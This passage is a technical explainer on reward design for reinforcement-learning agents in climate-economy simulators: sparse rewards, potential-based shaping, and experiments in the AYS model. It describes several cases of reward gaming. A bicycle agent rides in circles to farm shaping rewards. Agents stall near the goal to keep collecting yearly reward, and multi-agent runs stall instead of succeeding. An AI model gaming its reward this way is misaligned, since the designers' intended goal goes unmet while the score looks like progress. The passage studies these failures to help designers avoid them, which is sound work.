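The last assumption explains why Deep Sea seems to show the opposite. Each row added to Deep Sea delays the reward by a step and also halves the chance that a random path ends at the chest. A government that decides by coin toss whether to be strict each year also breaks the assumption, since its share of strict years clusters more tightly around half as the number of years grows. Delay by itself may make learning only somewhat harder, but it makes learning much harder when each extra year is another chance to miss the goal. Vastola and Rajan don't claim that their model explains sparse rewards in every environment.

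In the same model, better exploration removes much of the slowdown. If the agent explores widely while it is far from the target and narrows its search as it gets closer, learning time grows with the cube of the initial distance, so starting six units away takes about 3.4 times as long as starting four units away. But the ideal search spreads out along the line from the agent's current endpoint to the target, so computing it requires knowing where the target is. The search can widen in a similar way without knowing this when the target's position varies a lot between episodes and the agent observes information about it. This is a reason to try training a simulated government from many starting conditions, though the model doesn't show that it would work there.

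The best discount factor for learning also depends on how the rewards are spread out. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained agents to collect 40 items from a grid and tried ten values of γ. When the items lay in tight clusters, the agents collected most with γ = 0.938, which corresponds to looking about 16 steps ahead. When the items were more scattered, the best value was 0.969, or about 32 steps. A larger γ also worked better when there were fewer items.

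In a second task with one large reward at a goal, discount factors (γ) between 0.969 and 0.998 did best, and γ = 1 (no discounting) did worse. This is a problem for a 0/1 end-state reward, because its expected return equals the probability of success only without discounting. The experiments used small grids and five to ten random seeds, so these values shouldn't be carried over to a climate simulator.

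### The bicycle that rode in circles

The obvious response to a late reward is to add earlier ones, which is called reward shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used it to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because it earned rewards on the half of each circle that approached the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

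Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a row of states. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The agent can then gain 1 per round trip by stepping back and forth indefinitely, and without discounting, the total eventually exceeds the 100 for reaching the goal.

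A policy simulator allows many cycles of this kind. If a government earns a bonus for every year that carbon emissions fall, and loses nothing when they rise, it can let emissions surge for a few years and then collect the bonus for cutting them again.

### Potential-based shaping

The remedy is to charge as much for losing ground as the agent earns for gaining it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the exact form. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

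F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. Φ can be almost any function, including a bad guess about which states are promising.

The proof is short. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. The same cancellation works for an episode of any length N, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, sets out:

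return with shaping = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't influence. If Φ is zero in the final state, shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of every episode that starts in s₀, so their ranking doesn't change. Chance events don't affect this result, because subtracting a constant from every outcome also subtracts it from the average.

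The result also holds for each decision. With shaping, the value of action a in state s becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so every action in that state loses the same amount and the best action stays the same. Klassen notes that values change this way under any policy, not only the optimal one, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

In the row of states, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 would add 3 to the reward for each step forward and subtract 3 for each step back. A round trip then has a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping. For the same reason, an agent can't keep collecting a bonus by lingering in an intermediate state, which is the danger Van Roy identified. A government that stays in the middle of an energy transition with potential Φ receives a shaping reward of (γ − 1)Φ a year, which is zero without discounting and slightly negative with it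 if Φ is positive.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if an extra reward doesn't have this form, adding it changes the best policy in at least one environment. A designer who knows the simulator well may still find another form that does no harm there, but there is no general guarantee. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing every change to a reward that preserves the set of optimal policies for a given task.

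Deep Sea is a clear example of how a good potential helps learning. Let Φ be the number of columns the agent has moved to the right, divided by N, and ignore discounting. Each move to the right before the last row now earns a shaping reward of 1/N, minus a penalty of 0.01/N, so the agent has an immediate reason to keep going. But the designer had to know that the chest was on the right and was probably worth opening. Shaping makes exploration easier by supplying knowledge that the agent would otherwise have to discover. If the chest holds a bomb, the best policy is still to avoid it, but the agent will spend its early episodes heading towards it.

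Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout training as an agent without shaping whose initial value estimates include the potential. Φ therefore works as a first guess about how good each state is. The ideal guess is the state's true optimal value, which would leave the agent almost nothing to learn, but the designer needs the agent because those values are unknown.

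The benefit of potential-based shaping also depends on the learning algorithm. If an algorithm evaluates decisions by the return over the rest of the episode, without using estimates of later states, shaping shifts every return from a given state by the same constant. This may make the updates less noisy, but it doesn't change which actions they favor. Even where the method applies well, the gain can be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and finds only a marginal improvement in learning speed. The main advantage there was that the extra rewards needed less careful tuning, because their size mattered much less.

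### The final state

The guarantee fails if Φ isn't zero where the episode stops. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. It will prefer the ending with no reward for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.10, which includes every discount factor anyone would use for climate policy.

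The potential of the final state has to be zero, so that the last shaping reward cancels the potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but shows here that this doesn't solve the problem. The leftover term then contains the potential of the second-to-last state, which also depends on what the agent did.

This condition is easy to break in a policy simulator because most episodes end at a time limit rather than a natural goal. An 80-year run can end in any state, and the potential must be zero in whichever state that is. The same state can keep its normal potential in episodes that pass through it earlier. If the designer defines Φ as, say, the share of energy from renewables and forgets to set it to zero at the end of the run, the agent will receive a final bonus of γ⁸⁰ times that share, and a signal meant only to aid training will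 become part of the goal.

In simulators with several governments, shaping can also create new equilibria. Grześ considers a game in which two agents jointly reach outcomes worth 10, 9 or −10. The outcome worth −10 isn't an equilibrium, because one of the agents can do better by changing its move, but a large enough potential on that final state makes it one. Researchers simulating climate negotiations could then mistake a failure of cooperation caused by their own shaping for a finding about the negotiations.

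### A carbon limit as a payment and as a potential

A designer can use the same variable, such as distance from a carbon limit, either as a yearly payment or as a potential, and the results are very different. Suppose that a simulated world starts 40 units of carbon above the limit and runs for 40 years without discounting. The task's own reward is 100 if carbon is at the limit in year 40 and 0 otherwise. Consider three routes:

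- On the fast route, carbon falls by 4 units a year and reaches the limit in year 10, where it stays.
- On the slow route, it falls by 1 unit a year and reaches the limit in year 40.
- On the near-miss route, it follows the fast route for nine years and then stays 4 units above the limit for good.

The agent's yearly reward is minus the distance remaining at the end of that year. On the fast route the distances are 36, 32, 28 and so on down to 0, which add up to 180. On the slow route they are 39, 38, 37 and so on down to 0, which add up to 780. On the near miss they add up to 180 over the first nine years and then stay at 4 for 31 years, for a total of 304.

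If the potential Φ is minus the distance, the agent gains 1 for each unit the distance falls during the year and loses 1 for each unit it rises. The fast route receives ten rewards of 4, and the slow route receives forty rewards of 1. The near miss receives nine rewards of 4, then a final 4 when the potential goes to zero in the last year. All three totals are 40, which is −Φ(s₀).

| Route | Task's own reward | Total of yearly payments | Return with yearly payments | Total of potential-based payments | Return with potential |
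|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | −180 | −80 | 40 | 140 |
| Slow | 100 | −780 | −680 | 40 | 140 |
| Near miss | 0 | −304 | −304 | 40 | 40 |

This follows from the definitions, not from a reported experiment. It shows which routes each reward favours, but not how quickly an agent would find them.

With yearly rewards, the agent prefers the fast route to the slow one by 600 points, even though the task's own reward treats them as equal. It also prefers the near miss, which fails, to the slow route, which succeeds. The reward for success would have to exceed 476 to reverse this second preference. With the potential, the two successful routes tie and the near miss is 100 points behind, as in the original task.

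Whether the yearly reward is a mistake depends on what the designer wants. If every year above the limit does damage, the fast route is better, and a yearly penalty belongs in the task's own reward, sized to reflect the damage. If distance from the limit is only a hint about how to reach a good end state, it should go into the potential. If someone instead adds a penalty to speed up training and picks its size by trial and error, the policy may favor the fast route more than the designer intended.

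Adding a potential also preserves the faults of the original reward. If an end-state reward does not penalize a long depression along the way, no choice of Φ will correct that.

### Keeping the reward sparse

Other methods keep the task's reward unchanged and change how the agent explores. Uncertainty-driven exploration sends the agent towards states and actions it knows little about, as the optimistic and randomised agents did in Deep Sea. Uncertainty is hard to estimate in a large simulator, where the agent never sees exactly the same state twice and has to judge how much one unfamiliar economy resembles another. Osband and colleagues point out that popular bonuses for rarely visited states work well only when the measure of familiarity fits the task. Otherwise, an agent could spend a long time exploring unusual combinations of output and carbon that are irrelevant to a good policy.

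Hindsight relabelling lets an agent learn from failed episodes. The agent receives a goal as part of its input, for example a warming target of 2°C. If an episode ends at 2.6°C, the algorithm stores it a second time as a successful attempt to reach 2.6°C. The agent gradually learns how to reach many different temperatures, including ones closer to the original target. This should suit goals that lie on a scale. It would help much less if nearly every failed episode ended in the same stagnant fossil-fuel economy, because relabelling those episodes would only teach the agent how to reach that outcome.

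Hierarchical methods split decisions between two levels. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-level agent on search-and-rescue tasks. The upper level sets a new subgoal every K steps and learns from the task's sparse reward. The lower level chooses the actions, and its reward at every step is the negative of the distance to the current subgoal. The two-level agent had a higher success rate, covered the search area more efficiently and converged better than a one-level version of the same algorithm.

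The arithmetic of Deep Sea suggests why this can help. If a government sets a subgoal every ten years, an 80-year episode contains eight upper-level decisions. If each decision is between two subgoals, there are only 256 possible sequences. This argument assumes that the lower level can learn to reach any subgoal it receives and that at least one of the possible sequences is good.

However, the lower level's reward is itself a yearly signal, based only on distance from the subgoal and not on any harm done in reaching it. If the subgoal were to halve emissions in ten years, nothing in that reward would discourage a recession that halved them in two. The upper level could learn to set less demanding subgoals, but only if the task's own reward penalizes the recession.

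## Experiments that swap the reward in one climate-economy model

Two groups of researchers have trained agents in the AYS model on different rewards while keeping the simulator and the agents' options the same. The model is small enough that a reader can check much of what happened by hand, which makes it easier to separate the effects of the reward from those of the simulator and the training.

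### A simulated world with about twenty years to act

Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, used the model to demonstrate an algorithm that sorts the states of a system by how safe they are. Each variable has one equation:

- **Excess carbon:** dA/dt = E − A/50. Emissions E add carbon to the atmosphere, and oceans, plants and soil remove one fiftieth of the excess each year.
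- **Economic output:** dY/dt = (β − θA) · Y. Output has a basic growth rate β of 3% a year, and climate damage reduces growth in proportion to carbon. The two cancel out at 350 gigatonnes of carbon (GtC).
- **Renewable knowledge:** dS/dt = R − S/50. Knowledge builds up as the world produces renewable energy R, and the world forgets one fiftieth of it each year.

The economy needs energy in proportion to its output. The share that comes from fossil fuels is

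Γ = 1 / (1 + (S/σ)²)

where σ is the break-even level of knowledge, at which renewables cost the same as fossil fuels and supply half the energy.

The simulation starts with 240 GtC of excess carbon, output of $70 trillion a year, and one eighth of the break-even knowledge. With these values, the equations give a fossil share of more than 98%. The world emits about 10 GtC a year, nature absorbs about half of that, and output grows by 0.9% a year. Renewable knowledge is shrinking because the tiny renewable sector adds less knowledge than is lost.

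Each year, the government can do nothing, slow growth, support an energy transition, or combine the last two. Slowing growth halves β to 1.5%. Climate damage already subtracts about 2.1 percentage points, so output then shrinks by 0.6% a year. The energy transition halves the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, which lowers the break-even level by 29%. At first this cuts emissions by less than 2%, but renewable knowledge starts to grow. Early decisions therefore strongly affect outcomes decades later but barely change carbon in the year the government makes them.

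A state is acceptable if excess carbon is below 345 GtC, which corresponds to a concentration of 450 parts per million, and output is above $40 trillion, its level in 2000. At the starting rate of about 5 GtC a year, excess carbon reaches its limit in roughly twenty years.

Without management, every path leads to one of two fixed points. At the green fixed point, excess carbon is zero, and output and renewable knowledge grow forever. At the black fixed point, there is no renewable energy, output stays at $48 trillion, and excess carbon is 350 GtC, just above the limit. Kittel and colleagues describe both as rather extreme cases and regard the model's long-run behaviour as conceptual. They also estimated the break-even level very coarsely, although the outcome depends on how fast renewable knowledge grows relative to carbon.

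### The rewards

Strnad and colleagues tried the survival reward, which gives 1 for each year inside the boundaries, and a reward equal to the distance from the boundaries. Wolf's (2022) master's thesis, *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, used the distance reward and added two others. The first penalizes action by giving the agent the full distance reward in a year when it does nothing, half if it uses one measure, and a quarter if it uses both. The second is a sparse reward of 1 for reaching the green fixed point, −1 for crossing a boundary and 0 otherwise.

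The sparse reward has three values, although it is sometimes grouped with binary end-state rewards. An episode earns −1 if it crosses a boundary, 0 if it ends near the black fixed point without crossing one, and a higher reward if it reaches the green fixed point. Unlike with a 0/1 reward, an agent can therefore improve, from −1 to 0, before it ever finds the green fixed point.

The table gives the reward for one year in several states. In the managed fossil economy, which Kittel and colleagues describe, the government repeatedly slows growth to keep carbon just under the limit. The distance values follow from Wolf's formula.

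| State | Survival | Distance | Distance, with both measures in use | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.275 | 0.069 | 0 |
| Managed fossil economy | 1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0 |
| Green fixed point | 1 | 1.745 | 0.436 | 1 |

In all of these experiments, crossing a boundary also ends the episode, and this rule shapes the result as much as any of the rewards. Kittel and colleagues found that, from the present state of the world, a government in the model must choose between two options. It can exceed the carbon limit for a while and then reach a region that is safe without management, or it can stay within the limits and manage growth forever. An agent whose episode ends at the limit can never choose the temporary overshoot, however good the world would be afterwards. Anyone who considered a short overshoot acceptable would need to change this rule as well as the reward.

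### How distance weights the variables

A distance from the boundaries sounds neutral, but it depends on the units. Carbon is in gigatonnes, output in dollars and knowledge in gigajoules, so the designer has to put them on a common scale before adding them up. Wolf used

normalised value = value / (value + starting value)

which puts every variable between 0 and 1 and sets each one to 0.5 at the start. The reward is the squared distance from the point (0.59, 0.37, 0), which combines the carbon limit, the output floor and zero renewable knowledge:

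r = (a − 0.59)² + (y − 0.37)² + s²

Here a, y and s are the normalised values of A, Y and S. At the start all three are 0.5, and at the green fixed point they are 0, 1 and 1.

| State | From carbon | From output | From renewable knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.250 | 0.275 |
| Green fixed point | 0.348 | 0.397 | 1.000 | 1.745 |

Renewable knowledge supplies 91% of the reward at the start and 57% at the green fixed point. These weights are an unintended result of the scale and the reference points. The reference point for knowledge is zero, far from its starting value, while the carbon limit and the output floor are close to the starting values of carbon and output.

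Near the start, a 50% increase in renewable knowledge raises the yearly reward by 0.11, while cutting excess carbon by a third raises it by about 0.03. Letting carbon rise to the limit lowers the yearly reward by only 0.008, or 3%. Crossing the limit ends the episode, so the agent has a strong incentive to avoid crossing it but almost no incentive to keep a margin.

Kittel and colleagues introduced this scale so that their algorithm could handle variables with no upper limit. They noted that changing the reference values does not qualitatively affect their results. That holds for finding which states can reach which others, but not for a reward built from distances. If the reference value for knowledge were the break-even level instead of the starting level, knowledge would contribute 0.012 at the start, about a third of the total. The reward would then weight the variables differently, even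 though the simulated world would be the same.

Strnad and colleagues described the scale differently, measuring distance in units of the gap between the present state and the boundaries. Taken literally, their description gives carbon and output equal weight at the start, whereas Wolf's version gives output about twice the weight of carbon. They also referred to a distance rather than a squared distance. Wolf's rough figure for the reward near the start, 0.5, is closer to the plain distance of 0.52 than to the squared value, so the code may not have squared the distance. Renewable knowledge is just as dominant either way, but without squaring, the green fixed point would be worth about 2.5 times as much per year as the start, instead of 6.3 times.

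The publications also give different carbon limits. Kittel and colleagues and Strnad and colleagues give 345 GtC, while Wolf gives 345 in one place and 945 in another. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a shorter paper based on the same line of work, gives 600. The pre-industrial atmosphere held about 600 GtC, so 945 is the same limit as 345, expressed as total carbon instead of excess carbon, and 600 looks like the pre-industrial level. The experiments probably used 345, because only that value gives the normalised limit of 0.59 that Wolf used in the reward (345/(345 + 240) = 0.59, whereas 600 would give 0.71 and 945 would give 0.80). Anyone who rebuilt the experiments with the printed value of 600 would be training agents on an easier problem.

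### Survival in a fossil-fuel economy

Strnad and colleagues found that agents given the distance reward always reached the green fixed point after enough training. Some agents given the survival reward also reached it, but others settled in a fossil-fuel economy close to the boundaries. Kittel and colleagues call this region the backwaters. A government there can stay within the boundaries indefinitely, but only by repeatedly managing growth, and it can no longer reach the region where management can stop.

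Under the model's equations, if the government slows growth in about one year out of five, the basic growth rate averages 2.7%. Carbon then settles at 315 GtC, and climate damage cancels the remaining growth. Output stays at about $43.5 trillion, 38% below where it started, and renewable knowledge falls to zero. The survival reward gives this economy 1 point a year, the same as one with no excess carbon and unlimited growth. No policy could earn more, so an agent that ends up there hasn't failed to learn.

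The two groups of agents acted alike at first. They combined slower growth with the energy transition, then relied mainly on the energy transition as output approached its floor. If the world had accumulated enough renewable knowledge by then, the path turned up towards green growth; otherwise it turned down towards the fossil economy. The distance reward strongly favours the turn towards green growth because of the weight it gives to renewable knowledge.

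Strnad and colleagues illustrated the difference with 200 simulations that stayed within the boundaries. The half that used the distance reward went to the green side, and the other half, which used the survival reward, went to the fossil side. These were examples of successful management, so they don't show how often survival-rewarded agents make each choice. But regardless of how often it happens, the survival reward itself means that an agent can end in the backwaters.

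Discounting adds a second weakness. Strnad and colleagues used γ = 0.96, which makes permanent survival worth 25 points at the start. Surviving for a hundred years and then crossing a boundary is worth 24.6. An agent that learns from noisy estimates could easily miss the difference between these two outcomes, which is less than 2%.

Strnad and colleagues' agents also found paths from the world's present state to the green region that don't cross the carbon limit. Kittel and colleagues, using an earlier algorithm, had concluded that no combination of the measures could achieve this. That algorithm divides the possible states into a grid and approximates the dynamics locally, so it may have missed such a narrow passage.

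### Success rates with three rewards

Wolf compared four learning algorithms. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table of estimates, and DuelDDQN is an improved version of DQN. Both store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. A2C and PPO are actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses the actions and another estimates how good the resulting states are. A2C and PPO learn mainly from what the current policy has just done.

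Wolf trained each algorithm on each reward for 500,000 simulated years, repeated every run with three random seeds, and used γ = 0.99 throughout. The success rates are the shares of training episodes that reached the green fixed point:

| Reward | DQN | DuelDDQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Distance with action costs | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.02 |

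Every algorithm did best with the distance reward, even though this measure favours agents trained on a reward for reaching the goal.

Most of the differences are too large to be due to the choice of seeds. DQN's success rate is 0.16 lower with the sparse reward than with the distance reward, and the standard deviation across seeds is about 0.03 for each. DQN's drop from 0.59 to 0.49 when action costs are added is less certain, because the results with action costs varied more between seeds and there were only three seeds.

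In this model, the agent reaches the green fixed point by building up renewable knowledge quickly. Renewable knowledge also makes up most of the distance reward, so the agent receives a fairly good hint every year. A yearly reward based on output alone would arrive just as often, but it would penalise the early slowdown in growth that successful agents relied on. The results therefore don't show that yearly rewards are easier to learn from in general. Neither group reports an experiment that removes renewable knowledge from the distance reward, which would show how much of the advantage comes from the hint.

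The failures of A2C and PPO under action costs illustrate the exploration problem described earlier. Both algorithms learned to do nothing, which earns 0.275 at the start, while using both measures earns 0.069. An agent that uses both measures for 37 of the first 50 years and the energy transition alone for the other 13 gives up roughly 9 points, assuming the underlying reward stays near its starting level. It could earn that back in less than six years near the green fixed point, but it would have to get there first to learn this.

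With the sparse reward, A2C and PPO reached average returns of about −0.5. They almost never succeeded, so about half their episodes must have crossed a boundary and most of the rest earned 0. Wolf found that these agents tended to drift towards the black fixed point. They had learned to avoid the worst outcome but not to reach the best one, which is possible because the reward gives 0 to episodes that neither succeed nor cross a boundary.

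### Tuning, and what the success rate counts

The main weakness of the comparison is that Wolf tuned the algorithms on the distance reward and then used the same settings for the other rewards. Wolf used an automated search to find the learning rate, amount of exploration and other settings that gave the highest average reward over the first 100,000 steps. Wolf acknowledges that the tuning seems to have overfitted to the distance reward.

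The falls in success rate are consistent with this. DQN had 32 tuning runs and lost 0.16 when Wolf switched to the sparse reward. DuelDDQN had just over 100 and lost 0.41, and PPO had 229 and lost 0.58. A2C had 67, but its success rate on the distance reward was already too low to fall much. Four algorithms are too few to establish a pattern, and the more heavily tuned ones also differ in other ways. Still, plain DQN lost the least of the three good performers, even though it is the simplest.

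Exploration is the setting most likely to have mattered. A2C and PPO receive a small bonus for varying their choices, and the search selected very low values for it. Under the distance reward, more exploration tended to go with lower scores because the agent already had useful guidance. The sparse reward and the action costs remove that guidance or make it misleading, so the same agents probably needed a much larger bonus.

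In a separate experiment, Wolf kept the distance reward but gave the agents extra information about how fast each variable was changing. A2C's success rate rose from 0.12 to 0.32, but PPO's fell from 0.60 to 0.39. More information should not make the task harder, and Wolf blames the fall on settings tuned to the original version. Changing the agents' information without changing the reward therefore had an effect as large as some of the differences in the table.

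Wolf and colleagues used the same four algorithms, number of seeds and length of training in the 2023 paper. PPO again did best with the distance reward and underperformed with the others, while the two DQN versions were fairly consistent. The paper says the agents were "tuned separately" but doesn't specify whether this means for each algorithm or also for each reward. If they were also tuned for each reward, the results would be considerably better evidence that the reward itself caused the differences in performance.

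The success rate covers the whole of training, so it mixes how well an agent eventually performed with how quickly it learned. On the distance reward, PPO had the highest average returns by the end of training, about 400 compared with 300 to 350 for the DQN versions, but its success rate was lower than DuelDDQN's because it learned more slowly.

Counting by episode makes this worse, because failed episodes are shorter than successful ones. If an agent fails after 25 years in every episode for its first 50,000 steps, it records 2,000 failures. If it then succeeds in every episode for the remaining 450,000 steps, taking 450 years each time, it records 1,000 successes. Its success rate is one third, although it was succeeding for 90% of its training time. Counting this way lowers the success rate of agents that arrive late, which the distance reward encourages, so that reward's real advantage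 may be larger than it appears in the table.

Some failures were probably unavoidable, which would put the highest achievable success rate below 1, but nobody has calculated that rate. Each episode started with slightly different levels of carbon and output, and when both were high, every algorithm crossed the carbon limit. A richer economy is harder to keep within the limit in this model because it needs more energy before renewables are ready. After training on the distance reward, DQN and DuelDDQN succeeded and failed from exactly the same starts, which Wolf takes to mean they may have reached the best possible performance.

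### Action sequences

The DQN agents that reached the green fixed point began in much the same way, whichever reward they had trained on. Wolf and colleagues report that these agents preferred to combine slower growth with the energy transition for the first 23 years. Over the first 50 years, about 75% of their actions were this combination and 25% were the energy transition alone.

Wolf and colleagues connect this with the argument for early action on climate change. Within the model, the finding holds whichever reward is used, but the equations almost guarantee it. Carbon is twenty years from its limit and renewable knowledge shrinks without support, so a government that waits has very little chance of success. The comparison also includes only agents that succeeded, and these are bound to resemble each other where the model allows few ways to succeed.

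The early slowdown in growth depends even more on the model. The government can choose only one strength of energy transition, and Kittel and colleagues found that a stronger version would greatly enlarge the set of states from which the world can reach the green region while staying within the limits. An agent that could set a higher carbon tax might not need to shrink the economy at all. Wolf and colleagues call the implications of their results modest because the environment is simplistic.

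After the first few decades, the agents' behavior differed by reward. Agents trained on the distance reward kept intervening, often by slowing growth, even when the world was already heading toward the green fixed point. The DQN agents trained with action costs used both measures, then only the energy transition, and then neither, letting the system reach the fixed point on its own. Agents trained on the sparse reward followed a similar sequence.

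Wolf's penalties for acting partly explain when the agents acted. Each measure takes away a percentage of that year's reward, so using both loses 0.21 at the start but 1.31 near the green fixed point. The penalty therefore grows as the state of the world improves. A real carbon tax or recession doesn't become six times as costly because the climate has improved. A fixed yearly penalty would remove this extra incentive to act early, although the successful agents on the other rewards acted early without it.

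Wolf concluded from the similar paths that action costs had not introduced significant bias. That seems reasonable for the overall shape of the paths, but it is based on trajectories from one starting point. The sparse reward also ignores the costs of getting to the goal and, with discounting, favours early arrival, so it is not a neutral standard.

### Earning more by arriving late

The continued slowing of growth is a side effect of rewarding the agent every year in an episode that ends when it reaches its goal. Near the green fixed point, the agent earns about 1.7 points a year. It would do better to stay just outside the goal than to reach it, because reaching it ends the episode and forfeits the remaining rewards, which are worth about 169 points with 500 years left and γ = 0.99.

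Strnad and colleagues anticipated this. When a simulation had nearly converged on a fixed point, they stopped it and added an estimate of the remaining reward, assuming the agent would keep receiving the latest yearly reward until the time limit. Wolf kept this correction. An agent that reaches a fixed point early receives its later rewards all at once, so it no longer loses them when the simulation stops.

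But the correction removes the incentive to delay only if the reward has stopped changing. Suppose that the agent would receive r a year if it finished now. If it waits a year, it receives w during that year and r′ a year afterwards. With a distant time limit, the gain from waiting is

(w − r) + γ/(1 − γ) · (r′ − r)

With γ = 0.99, the multiplier γ/(1 − γ) is 99. An agent would therefore give up 0.1 points this year to raise its final yearly reward by 0.002, because the estimate repeats that improvement for centuries. The agent therefore has a reason to keep adjusting its position before it finishes.

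Wolf's trajectories fit this account. The agents slowed growth late in the episode and took a curved path that kept them further from the carbon limit. Wolf argues that they maximized reward by staying in the simulation, and that slowing output moved them further from the boundary despite the correction. No experiment separates these two reasons.

The policy these agents learned amounts to holding back growth after renewables have already taken over. A modeller who had trained agents only on the distance reward might report this as a finding about the benefits of slower growth. Agents trained on the other rewards stopped intervening, which shows that this restraint isn't needed to reach the goal. Using the distance as a potential, as in the shaping method described earlier, would also have removed the incentive to hold back growth, provided the potential was zero in the final state.

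The same problem appeared in a multi-agent version of the AYS model, where the agents received more reward by stalling than by reaching the green fixed point. The average return can then rise during training while the success rate falls, so a modeller who watches only the return would mistake stalling for progress.

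## Experiments with several regions that have different rewards

In the single-agent AYS experiments, one government ran the whole world, and its reward only had to reflect what the designer counted as a good outcome. When each region has its own agent, the reward is also an assumption about what that region's government wants. A designer who considers output a poor measure of welfare might still reward a simulated region for output, because real governments often pursue it.

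In their position paper, Rudd-Jones and colleagues distinguish two uses for multi-region simulations. Researchers can study how the regions interact, in which case each reward is a guess about a region's motives. Or they can plan for one region and use models to simulate the others. The planning region's reward is then a choice of goal, while the other regions' rewards are still guesses.

Training several agents together also changes how each one learns. A single agent trains in a simulator with fixed rules, but with several agents, the result of one region's carbon tax depends on what the other regions do, which changes as they learn. A region that cuts emissions early in training, while its neighbours act at random, may learn that cutting emissions doesn't increase its reward and stop before its neighbours have learned to cut theirs.

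### One atmosphere, several economies

In *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with reinforcement learning explored socio-environmental simulations* (2025, first posted in October 2024), Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz split the AYS world into regions. Each region has its own output and stock of renewable knowledge, and the regions share only the excess carbon variable. A region observes the carbon level and its own two variables, but not its neighbours' economies. Each agent learns separately with its own copy of PPO.

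The experiments used three rewards:

- The distance reward is the one from the single-agent experiments, applied to each region's own variables and the shared carbon level.
- The output reward is the region's normalised output minus the floor. It is worth about 0.14 a year at the start and 0.64 at the green fixed point.
- The carbon reward is the normalised excess carbon. It pays for more carbon, not less, so it falls from 0.5 at the start to 0 at the green fixed point.

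Rudd-Jones and colleagues call the carbon reward peculiar and slightly unrealistic. They included it to see how the algorithm copes with an outright opponent.

When every region had the distance reward, the world usually reached the green fixed point:

| Regions | Starting conditions | Training steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 120 million | 87.7% |
| 6 | Identical | 300 million | 90.9% |
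| 8 | Identical | 300 million | 90.1% |
| 6 | Different | 600 million | 93.0% |
| 8 | Different | 600 million | 94.1% |

Splitting the world into regions needn't prevent success, given enough training. But these figures don't show that eight governments manage the climate better than one, because the larger groups trained for two and a half to five times as long, their results come from only two random seeds, and the single agent's rate varied by about 8 percentage points.

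The regions use the same reward formula, but each is rewarded only for its own distance from the boundaries. Most of that reward comes from renewable knowledge, which a region builds by supporting its own energy transition. A region that free-rides would therefore lose most of its reward, whatever its neighbours did. Crossing the carbon limit also ends the episode for every region. Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe the regions' behaviour as cooperation emerging from a shared goal, but this is a fairly easy test of cooperation because so much of the benefit goes to the region that acts.

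### One region rewarded for output

When one of two regions had the output reward instead of the distance reward, the success rate fell to 7%. When that region had the carbon reward instead, the other region, which still had the distance reward, could not bring the world to the green fixed point. Groups of three regions followed the same pattern. Two regions with the distance reward and one with the output reward could still succeed, but much less often than three regions with the distance reward.

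The region rewarded for output sometimes ends up in a green world because carbon slows growth in this model, which gives the region a reason to cut emissions. It consistently chose the energy transition but did not slow its growth, whereas successful single agents had slowed theirs for most of the first fifty years.

A rough calculation from the model's equations shows that if the whole world supports the energy transition but never slows growth, excess carbon passes the limit in about 23 years, when fossil fuels still supply about 94% of energy. If one of two equal regions also slows its growth every year, carbon doesn't reach the limit until around year 30, and by then it is rising by about 2 GtC a year instead of 5. Episodes start from slightly different values, so a slightly easier start might be enough to succeed, which would fit the low but nonzero success rate.

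An agent with the output reward never reached the green fixed point when it ran the world alone. Rudd-Jones and colleagues conclude that the reward has to make the effects of both carbon and output explicit. This may be too strong, because green growth can be the best outcome under the output reward as well. With γ = 0.99, growing until the carbon limit ends the episode in year 23 earns about 3 points, while the growth that a green path allows after year 100 is worth more than 10. The difficulty is that slowing growth lowers this reward for decades before it pays off, as with the strict legislation described earlier. On this reading the agent failed to find a policy that its own reward ranks higher, so better exploration might help as much as a different reward. (With γ = 0.96, most of the distant gain disappears and the ranking could reverse.)

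The algorithm may also have contributed to the failures with mixed rewards. Independent PPO treats the other agents' behaviour as part of the environment rather than modelling it. Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest methods that model the other regions or try to influence what they learn, such as opponent shaping. Until someone tries these methods, the 7% result applies only to agents trained with independent PPO on one combination of rewards.

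### The same reward with less climate damage

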